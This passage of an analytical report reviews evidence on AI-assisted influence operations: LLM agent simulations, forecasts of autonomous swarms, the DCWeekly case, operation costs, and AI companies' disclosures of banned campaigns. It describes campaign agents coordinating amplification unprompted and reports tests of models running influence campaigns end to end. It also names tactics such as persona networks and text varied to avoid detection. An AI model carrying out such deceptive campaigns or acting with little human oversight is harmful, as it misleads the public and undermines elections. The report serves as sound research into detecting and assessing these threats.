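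Qwen3-30B, one of the four models under test, judged the replies, and no person read them. It gave its own replies the lowest persona scores, so its scoring was not obviously biased in its own favour, but nobody checked whether human readers would agree with it. Olejnik repeated the scoring with the judge's randomness turned off and got almost the same numbers, which shows that the scores are stable but not that they are accurate. Olejnik concludes that small models can sustain durable personas, but the study treated each reply separately and did not test whether a model retains what its persona said a month earlier.

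The hardware requirements are modest. One of the four models, Gemini Nano, is built into Google's Chrome browser. Williams and colleagues estimated that generating 300 news articles a month would cost about $9 on a rented machine running Llama 3, or 30 cents through Google's paid service for Gemini, compared with $4,500 from a Chinese content service. The LLM figures cover only generation, not checking. Generation was already a small part of the total cost, so running a model at home saves little more money.

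A local judge could save much more if it replaced the human reviewer. Olejnik's study shows that such a pipeline runs, but not that its output is fit to post. Quelle and colleagues did check their judge against people and found 92 per cent agreement, but its task was simpler: deciding whether a post repeated a claim.

### Campaigns run by networks of agents

An LLM agent is an LLM connected to a memory and a set of actions it can take. In a social media simulation, each agent has an account on an imitation platform. Every round, the software shows each agent a feed, and the agent can post, comment, re-share or follow someone. Some agents run the campaign's accounts and the rest simulate ordinary users.

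In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a campaign in which ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users. The ordinary users were based on real Twitter profiles from 2020, and half of them leaned towards the candidate. The researchers compared three versions of the campaign. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and agree on tactics.

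| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Density of links among campaign agents (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in the posts that campaign agents re-shared (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
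| Comments per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents boosted each other's posts even when they did not know who their teammates were. Teammates made up nine of the 49 other accounts, so they would have received about 18 per cent of an agent's re-shares if it had re-shared at random and every account had posted equally often. They received 82 per cent, presumably because the agents' shared goal led them to choose each other's posts. Telling agents their teammates' names produced most of the further increase, and meetings added little.

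Orlando and colleagues call this coordination emergent and write that the agents had no explicit guidelines for it. According to their appendix, however, agents who knew their teammates were given explicit instructions to coordinate. Some of the increase from 82 to 96 per cent may therefore come from agents following those instructions. The version with only a shared goal is better evidence that coordination can arise unprompted. Every agent ran on the same LLM, and each version ran only three times.

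The engagement figures are weaker evidence. According to the appendix, a random draw with a fixed threshold determined which actions agents took, so the amount of re-sharing depends partly on a setting the researchers chose. The simulated users were also very receptive. More than 80 per cent of those who leaned towards the candidate had adopted the hashtag after seeing ten campaign posts. The simulation had no version in which people wrote the campaign, so it cannot show whether LLMs win more engagement than human operators.

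Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *IO Factory*. Their main tests had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, and one run had ten times as many of each. They ran each population with and without a campaign and compared how far opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 10. The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

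These shifts follow from assumptions about persuasion. When a civilian saw a relevant post, an LLM judge rated how persuasive it was. A formula then multiplied that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, an update rate the researchers set, and several other factors. A higher update rate would have produced larger shifts from the same posts. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real persuasion. The campaign also had one account for every ten civilians. In a country with 50 million social media users, that ratio would require five million accounts.

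Simulated audiences are themselves LLMs, and the evidence on how well they stand in for people is mixed. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which agents with demographic profiles reproduced 76 per cent of experimental findings in marketing research. It also cites work showing that agents vary less than people do and that results can change when researchers repeat a test. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that the developers of an earlier simulator, Y Social, showed that its agents wrote plausible threads but did not compare them with data from the platform it imitated.

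### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that campaigns will move from single posts to swarms. These would be groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. A swarm would also adjust to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight.

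Schroeder and colleagues base part of their forecast on data. They cite Williams and colleagues for the claim that readers rate falsehoods written by LLMs as more human than those written by people, although this was true of only two of the 13 LLMs. They also cite experiments in which groups of agents developed shared conventions, and Orlando and colleagues' simulation is consistent with those results. Schroeder and colleagues illustrate the risk that propaganda will contaminate the text used to train future LLMs with the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. They infer that the sites are meant for the software that collects training data.

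Schroeder and colleagues extrapolate in other parts of their argument. They suggest that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in its messages and keep personas active in communities for years, but they cite no operation that has done so. They reason that many seemingly independent accounts voicing the same opinion would make it look popular, that people would adjust their views to match, and that trust in elections and courts could suffer. They describe these harms as conditional on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

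Some simulated evidence goes against the fake chorus idea, which is central to the argument. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that a message from several sources had no reliable advantage over the same amount of exposure from one source. The audience consisted of LLM agents, so the result may not hold for people. *IO Factory* does not settle the question either, and it is not independent of the forecast, since Schroeder, Cha and Jonas Kunst worked on both.

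In April 2026, Anthropic reported tests of whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, lists managing personas and networks and coordinating the delivery of content among the model's weak points. An operator needs these abilities to run a swarm of accounts rather than just generate posts inexpensively. Anthropic has released newer models since then, so this limit may not last.

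Even a fully autonomous swarm would need to reach people whom earlier operations did not. Schroeder and colleagues cite Eady and colleagues' finding that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect, and use it to illustrate how the cost and speed of human operators limit a campaign. But the Russian posts went mostly to strong Republicans, and a faster campaign with the same followers would have reached the same narrow audience. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, closer coordination won more re-shares and helped the hashtag spread among users who opposed the candidate, but the users who engaged with the campaign's posts were no more diverse.

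## How real operations changed their output after adopting AI

Few operations leave a record of what they published both before and after they started using an LLM. The best-documented example is DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation.

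The operators used the site to plant invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Only a little more than a dozen planted stories are known. Nearly everything else on the site was news taken from other outlets, probably to make it look like a working newsroom. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how the site's output changed when the operators began rewriting this news with AI.

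### The switch at DCWeekly

Before 20 September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, often changing only the original outlet's name to DCWeekly's. From that day on, searches for passages from the articles found no match elsewhere. Wack and colleagues could still trace many of them to Fox News or Russian state media, because the originals had appeared the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures. One article from the first day contained a stray note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The paper uses 20 September in its analysis but gives the date as "on or near the 23rd" in one place.

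The researchers downloaded the site's publishing record before the BBC story came out and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The article numbering suggests that the operators had deleted only a handful.

The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown. Daily output was 2.4 times as high in the AI period. Based on the total number of articles, that implies roughly 65 to 80 articles a day before the switch and 160 to 195 after it. A second test, which looked for a jump in weekly output at the switch, also found a significant increase. That test relies heavily on the weeks just before the switch, when the site was unusually quiet, so the 2.4 figure is more reliable.

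A likely explanation for the increase is that the operators had been short of material before they used an LLM. The partisan sites they copied from published a limited number of articles on a limited range of subjects. With an LLM, they could take a neutral report from a much larger outlet and add the slant they wanted, or translate one from Russian. They also had the LLM score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use. Lower writing costs can't explain the increase, because the operators had been copying articles, which takes no more work than having an LLM rewrite them. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, and they did not know how many people worked on the site or what it cost.

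The stray notes also suggest that the operators published some articles without reading them first. They seem to have skipped the human reviewer in Musser's model and accepted some embarrassing mistakes instead.

Most of the extra articles were background for the planted stories, so Wack and colleagues are only partly right to describe the result as a larger quantity of disinformation. The added background may have made the site more convincing, but the operators did not necessarily invent more stories.

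### Range of topics and persuasiveness

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the article's entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share belonging to topic *i*. Entropy is zero if an article covers a single topic, and it rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper calls almost double, though it is an increase of about 55 per cent. Entropy also rose when the researchers repeated the calculation with between 4 and 48 topics.

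This is an odd way to measure a whole site's range, because it averages the entropy of individual articles. A site could publish one article on each of 28 topics and still score zero. The result therefore shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not whether the site covered more of them.

In a second analysis, which is easier to interpret, another language model scored articles from June and October 2023 from 0 to 1 on how well they matched statements such as "The text mentions guns."

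| Subject | June, before AI | October, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which probably accounts for some of the increase in international news. The increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. But Fox News covers different subjects from The Gateway Pundit, so the new mix of topics may simply reflect the change of sources, as they acknowledge.

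Researchers tested persuasiveness by surveying 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site adopted AI and ten from after. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read an article from either period agreed with its main claim much more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility were almost identical, and people were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles.

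The comparison was fairly demanding for the LLM because the older articles were by professional partisan writers. But the sample was small, with twenty articles on one subject, so a difference that is not statistically significant could still be real.

The study's closest measure of engagement is willingness to share. Wack and colleagues did not measure the site's traffic or count likes, shares or clicks on its articles. The yacht story spread widely, but it was one of the planted stories, so we can infer little from its success about the rewritten news published around it.

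### Large output from small teams

Anthropic's 2026 misuse report gives output figures for several operations that used Claude. The largest is for LKM Company, a French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. The agency registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. It had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real news, and sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and 318 of the articles were about Congo.

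The number of languages is more remarkable than the number of articles, because an agency that hired writers would have needed people fluent in about 20 languages and someone to manage them. Anthropic does not report how many people worked on the network, so outsiders cannot calculate its output per person.

One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, ran a fake news operation supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. A program requested material from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 picture descriptions for another AI model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, or about 100 batches. Other software turned the output into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for any of this.

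Before LLMs, one person with enough time could have invented 300 news stories, but also producing the pictures, narration and video would have been much harder. In this case, most of the process ran without supervision. But the operator's earlier output is unknown, and so is the share of these stories that appeared online.

A third operator, in Kenya, had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and advertised shops the same way. The operator had already decided on the message and sometimes supplied drafts, so Claude mostly added volume and made the wording more natural.

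Staff at Russian state media outlets used Claude to write articles, captions and scripts. Anthropic judges that this raised each person's output well beyond what they could have managed alone. That is plausible, but the company could not tell what share of the outlets' output came from Claude, and it did not compare the staff's output with what they produced in earlier months.

### Growth in Operation Overload

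Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, is a pro-Russian campaign that tries to waste journalists' time. Its operators make fake videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti, then ask newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify the material. According to *Operation Overload* (2024), an investigation by the Finnish software company CheckFirst, the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations by June 2024.

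According to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech later counted 230 different items from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. Monthly output rose from about 19 items to between 65 and 73, depending on whether the second period covers nine months or eight. The operators made most of the newer items with the help of AI, and the researchers attribute the growth to free consumer tools.

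AI probably contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show how much. By late 2024 investigators knew what to look for, so they may have found a larger share of the content. CheckFirst's *Webinar “Operation Overload”*, an announcement of the later findings, lists a record number of targets as well as a record amount of content, which may mean that the operators had more staff or money. Much of the content was also pictures and video, so the figures are weak evidence about language models.

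The campaign is still active. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) describes how it has targeted German state elections since June 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, investigated the same activity in *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) and found weaknesses that could make the campaign easier to detect.

AI has let other operations produce more content faster, but the quality has stayed low, according to *Cheap Tricks* (2025), a review of well-documented campaigns by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of the analysis firm Graphika. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network that uses LLMs to rewrite mainstream news, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. The review may exaggerate how bad the content is, because investigators are more likely to catch careless operators. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy described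 a more advanced system for profiling people and sending them tailored propaganda. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy looked for campaigns of that kind but had seen no compelling evidence of one.

The table compares the four best-documented cases.

| Operation | Output with AI | Output before AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly | About 160 to 195 articles a day | About 65 to 80 a day | Unknown |
| Operation Overload | 587 items in eight or nine months | 230 items in twelve months | Unknown |
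| French agency | At least 8,913 articles | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bangladeshi operator | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | Unknown | One |

None of these cases combines staff numbers with output from before and after, so none gives a measured change in output per person.

### The work that people still do

Some of the largest operations still employ many people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations", a programme of covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. According to one of these reports, the user's province had 300 operators, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams ran thousands of accounts and used AI for monitoring, translation and writing. They mostly used open-weight models on their own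 machines, and had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

These numbers come from the user's own reports, and officials have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors. OpenAI could not confirm the staffing or the use of local models, but it found hashtags, fake accounts and a website that matched other details in the reports.

Much of the work described in the reports would be hard to automate. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, forged documents from an American court, and put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. An LLM could help word a forged document, but someone still has to put up the posters. The reports don't include how many people the teams employed before they had AI, so we can't tell from them whether AI replaced anyone.

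One sign of a staff cut comes from surveillance, a field related to influence operations. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, which uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Surveillance and influence operations both involve a lot of reading and report writing, so similar cuts could happen in influence work.

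Smaller operations also still pay people to post and supervise. OpenAI documented a campaign that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and used a hired operator in Pakistan. The operator was told to post 20 times a day from every fake account and send daily progress updates. In another campaign OpenAI documented, a Russian manager sent detailed corrections to someone who was using ChatGPT to write articles for African news sites. The Iranian exile group MEK used a shared AI agent to produce content, but according to Anthropic, a committee still approved the work and staff corrected it.

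Operators often use LLMs for office work. KPBS (2025) reported that a Chinese operation had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how staff had set up and run the operation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to prepare reports for their superiors, according to Lautman (*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, 2026). These uses could save a fair amount of staff time without adding any posts, so the savings would not show up in counts of published content.

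When OpenAI published its first findings on influence operations in 2024, Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators were mixing human and AI writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly found that operators were adding AI to their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it. The Bangladeshi operation looks like an exception, since its whole production process depended on AI.

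Some operators still prefer copying text to generating it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a fake expert community that Russian operators promoted with AI-written posts. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Plagiarism costs almost nothing, and real academic writing may look more authoritative than anything the operators could have generated.

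### Where practitioners say AI saves effort

People who make political content for a living can describe savings that investigators don't see. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, conducted around the two countries' 2024 elections. The Indian group included influencers, advertisers and political consultants as well as people who track propaganda. The Taiwanese group included only people working against propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, who had to infer what the propagandists were doing from what appeared online.

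Interviewees described three main gains, the first of which was more varied wording. An Indian influencer said that when many accounts push the same hashtag, similar captions reveal that someone has paid for the posts, and that ChatGPT varied the wording more than a hired writer would. Operators in India still paid people to publish the posts because labour there was cheap.

AI also helped people work across languages. An Indian consultant's local staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages into rough English, which let the consultant take on campaigns anywhere in the country. The translations were for the team, and voters never saw them. In Taiwan, the founder of a research lab noticed suspicious accounts arguing in fluent Chinese and English on a Taiwanese forum and in American discussions at the same time. Defenders there used to spot mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting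 simplified characters to traditional ones, and AI makes those mistakes easier to avoid.

The third gain was the ability to work in several formats. A consultant showed the researchers how to turn a message that would once have been a static image into a video. Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms, which build audiences so they can sell advertising or access to those audiences, move from text to video.

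These gains go beyond a lower price for the same post, which is what Musser's formula measures. The people interviewed used AI to do things they would otherwise have done badly or not at all. Daepp and colleagues do not estimate the hours or money saved. They finished their fieldwork in June 2024, and some of the posting that Indian operators paid for then may now be automated, as it already was in Bangladesh.

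The interviews also suggest where money still goes. Campaigns that wanted a larger audience hired influencers or paid content farms to carry their posts.

### What operators spend

The most detailed price for an operation that uses an LLM comes from a sales proposal. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network best known for its Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments. The user also asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would recruit local agents and organise large events as well as work online. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

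This was an asking price, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried out the work on the ground. It still shows that a supplier with access to almost free text expected to charge a client a substantial sum. The documents OpenAI describes do not separate the cost of writing from other costs, but agents and events would presumably take much of the budget.

Figures for the cost per article are rare, but one comes from an advertising fraud case. In Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), DoubleVerify, a company that checks online adverts, estimates that the fraudsters spent less than $2.25 on each AI-generated article page. At that price, the French agency's 8,913 articles would have cost at most about $20,000. They would have cost about $134,000 at the roughly $15 an article charged by the Chinese content service that Williams and colleagues used for comparison.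 Neither price comes from an influence operation, and without AI the agency might have published far fewer articles instead of paying for them all.

At the lowest prices in *VEX-Bench*, generating the text would have cost a trivial part of the $2.25. The rest presumably went on things like images, websites and labour.

Output per person has very probably risen. Without AI, one person in Gaibandha probably could not have kept producing illustrated video news, and an advertising agency probably could not have staffed newsrooms in 20 languages. The evidence that operations have become cheaper to run is much thinner. None of the operations described here has left financial accounts as detailed as Project Lakhta's, let alone accounts from both before and after it adopted AI. DCWeekly's operators, the only ones with a detailed record from both periods, used the LLM to publish more, but it is unknown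 whether they also spent less.

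## How large an audience exposed operations reached

Most public figures on the audiences of AI-assisted operations come from the companies that supplied the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic ban operators who break their rules, then publish accounts of some of the operations with an estimate of how far each one spread. Like a case series in medicine, these accounts describe cases one by one, without a comparison group. They can show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because they include only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

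The usual conclusion from these disclosures is that AI-assisted operations fail to find an audience, but two operations spread much further than the rest. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* described posts and web articles about the US presidential election and other subjects. Most of the posts that investigators found had few or no likes, shares or comments. In September 2026, Anthropic likewise reported that most of the content it had found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered the two exceptions in October 2026. One of them was the first operation that OpenAI had placed in Category Five of the six-category Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spread.

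### How a case comes to light

A case usually begins when a company's own monitoring flags an account. Anthropic found seven of its nine 2026 cases through its own monitoring or investigations. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI about the Kenyan operator and one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian networks in Africa.

A social media platform would see only an operator's finished posts, but investigators at an AI company can read the operator's requests, which often reveal intentions that the posts conceal. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that uploaded its strategy report on building convincing Facebook personas.

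But AI companies can't see who reads those posts. Anthropic says it can't follow an operation once the content is live, so its investigators search public platforms for text that matches what Claude wrote. They found one exact match in a post on X by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa. In the case of a former Sputnik editor who wrote about Moldova, they found one matching Telegram post, which had about 2,000 views.

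Matching published text to a model's output is harder if someone has edited it. OpenAI recognised an article on a Ghanaian website even though someone had removed the dashes and garbled a sentence, but it would probably have missed a thorough rewrite. Engagement figures therefore cover only the posts that investigators found. A figure for typical posts can also hide exceptions. In Fish Food, an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none.

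Some of the engagement comes from the operation itself. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that posted about the South China Sea and Hong Kong. Often, the only replies and reposts came from other accounts in the network. For example, one account attacked two Hong Kong democracy activists, and another replied in their defence.

### Nineteen cases from 2025 and 2026

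Anthropic reported the first nine cases in the table, and OpenAI reported the other ten. The rating for Stop News is the revised one from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

| Operation | Origin | Main uses of the LLM | Observed engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African radio | Russian operator in Bangui | Scripts, posts, staff management | Daily broadcasts, no listener figures | 4 |
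| Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran | Campaign plans, posts in six languages | Sympathetic channels carried the content, no counts | 3 |
| Bengali fake news | Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, picture descriptions | Videos on several channels, no sign of wider spread | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | Briefings, UN testimony, files on critics | Activity on several platforms, no counts | 3 |
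| French agency's news sites | France | Writing and rewriting articles | Little from real audiences | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Turkey | Software, rewritten news | Millions of views on the operator's own dashboard | 2 |
| MEK network | Iranian exile group | Posts, impersonation, profiles of contacts | Authentic share unknown | 2 |
| Kenyan political tweets | Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
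| Russian state media | Russia | Articles, captions, scripts | About 2,000 views for one post; some text went on air | Unrated |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | Almost 100 articles placed; comments drew little | 4 (comments 2) |
| No Bell | Russia | Articles, posts | Articles on African news sites; about 3,000 followers for one Facebook page | Low 4 |
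| Trolling Stone | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere | Articles, comments | Articles on Argentine news sites; under ten reactions per typical Facebook post | Low 4 |
| Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Stop News | Russia | Articles, video scripts | 255,000 YouTube views; at most four retweets per post | 2 (first rated 3) |
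| Nine-emdash Line | China | Posts, comments | Little or none | 2 |
| STORM-2035 | Iran | Tweets | 150 to 350 views per typical tweet, no likes | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Comments, cartoons | Little or none | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments, comic strips | No sign of spread beyond its own activity | Unrated |

Of the 17 rated cases, three are in Category One, five in Category Two, four in Category Three, four in Category Four, one in Category Five and none in Category Six. These totals include Bogus Bylines once, under its higher rating.

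These proportions don't represent AI-assisted operations in general. Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable or new. OpenAI's ten are about a third of the 30 covert operations it has exposed (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that few of the operations OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two. Five of OpenAI's nine rated cases in the table do, which makes high ratings look more common than they are.

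Anthropic also applied its ratings inconsistently. It put the Emirati campaign in Category Three because it ran on several platforms, but put the Malaysian platform and the MEK network, which also used several platforms, in Category Two. The Category Three rating for the Bengali videos has a similar problem, as noted earlier. If the Emirati campaign and the Bengali videos both moved down, ten of the 17 cases would be in the lowest two categories.

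The scale doesn't measure audience size, so Stop News is in Category Two even with a quarter of a million views on YouTube. Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged cult leader in Argentina, is in Category Four with a few hundred followers on each of its Facebook pages.

### How later evidence lowered a rating

Stop News was a group of websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI suspects that a Russian marketing company ran it. The operators asked ChatGPT to turn long Russian texts into video scripts, French translations, descriptions and hashtags. An artificial newsreader, made with another company's tools, then read some of the scripts on YouTube and TikTok.

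In October 2024 OpenAI put the operation in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material as partners. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably invented. The operators had used technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

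The audience figures from 2025 are mixed. The X account for the main African site had 172 followers in August, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The videos did better, with the YouTube channel getting about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100 each. On TikTok, 56 videos averaged 105 likes and had between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the YouTube videos or cited them in the news media.

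A quarter of a million views is a small but not negligible number for a campaign aimed at several countries. The counts don't measure how many of the viewers were real people in Africa, or how long they watched.

The original rating depended on links that looked like cooperation from real websites, and other ratings depend on similar evidence. OpenAI put Trolling Stone in Category Four because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles, but could not confirm how the sites came to accept them.

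### What fake accounts achieved

Operations that depended on persona accounts or newly created pages mostly drew little attention. STORM-2035 posted about Iran's military strength from accounts that posed as Latinos. According to OpenAI (2025), its typical tweets had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The French agency promoted its 70 news sites with matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters, but most of the content Anthropic identified had little observable engagement from real people.

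The operators of Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. Although Americans were already worried about electricity prices, OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

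OpenAI published this case together with Tech and Tariffs, a Chinese campaign against US trade and technology policy. It connected Tech and Tariffs to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI had a commercial interest in both cases because it depends on data centres and on users' trust. It argued that the campaigns mattered because of whom they targeted, but acknowledged that they had achieved very little. The low rating suggests that OpenAI was not trying to exaggerate the threat to its industry.

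The Burke Institute, a fake expert community that claimed to be in Israel, reached somewhat more people. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Most of the ChatGPT-written posts promoting its site had few views. One operator also used ChatGPT to design logos for about a dozen Telegram channels aimed at audiences in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. The operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the whole operation at the low end of Category Three.

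The channels' follower counts are weak evidence that people wanted to read AI-written posts. Some of the channels posted about the institute only occasionally, and OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT-generated text on only one of them, the German-language channel Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). The counts may also include fake or inactive accounts.

*The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes the operation's reach as modest and the institute's website as still publishing. Fortune (2026) also reported that the website was still online after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute disputed the press coverage in an unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

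### Operations that used existing media

The operations that spread furthest used outlets that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the capital, Bangui. They had Claude write stories that favoured Russia and criticised France, in a style that would pass for local journalism. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, then the main Russian mercenary force in Africa, created and funded the station in 2017.

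The operation also got material onto the national broadcaster. It offered places on SputnikPro, a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime. Telegram channels and local news outlets carried the stories too. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, the highest rating it gave any of the nine cases.

A broadcast on an operation's own station is weak evidence of breakout. Anthropic put the MEK network in Category Two, even though the group has its own television and radio channels, because the content circulated mainly through its own media. The national broadcaster and the local news outlets are stronger grounds for putting the Bangui operation in Category Four, but Anthropic gives no listening figures for any of the outlets. Radio Lengo Songo had also been on air for years before Claude was available, so the audience it already had did not come from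 using AI.

Articles from the No Bell operation praised Russia and criticised Western governments. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that Godsin existed. On Facebook, one of the operation's pages had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer pages had almost none.

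Bogus Bylines used the same method on a larger scale. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles in English and to write the emails to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

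Bogus Bylines' almost 100 articles in about 15 months come to six or seven a month, which a small group of people could have written. The French agency published about ninety times as many on its own sites and stayed in Category Two. Getting articles past editors increased Bogus Bylines' reach more than volume increased the agency's. ChatGPT may have helped with this, because foreign operators' English has often exposed them. Bot Mutiny reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub told NPR that AI made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

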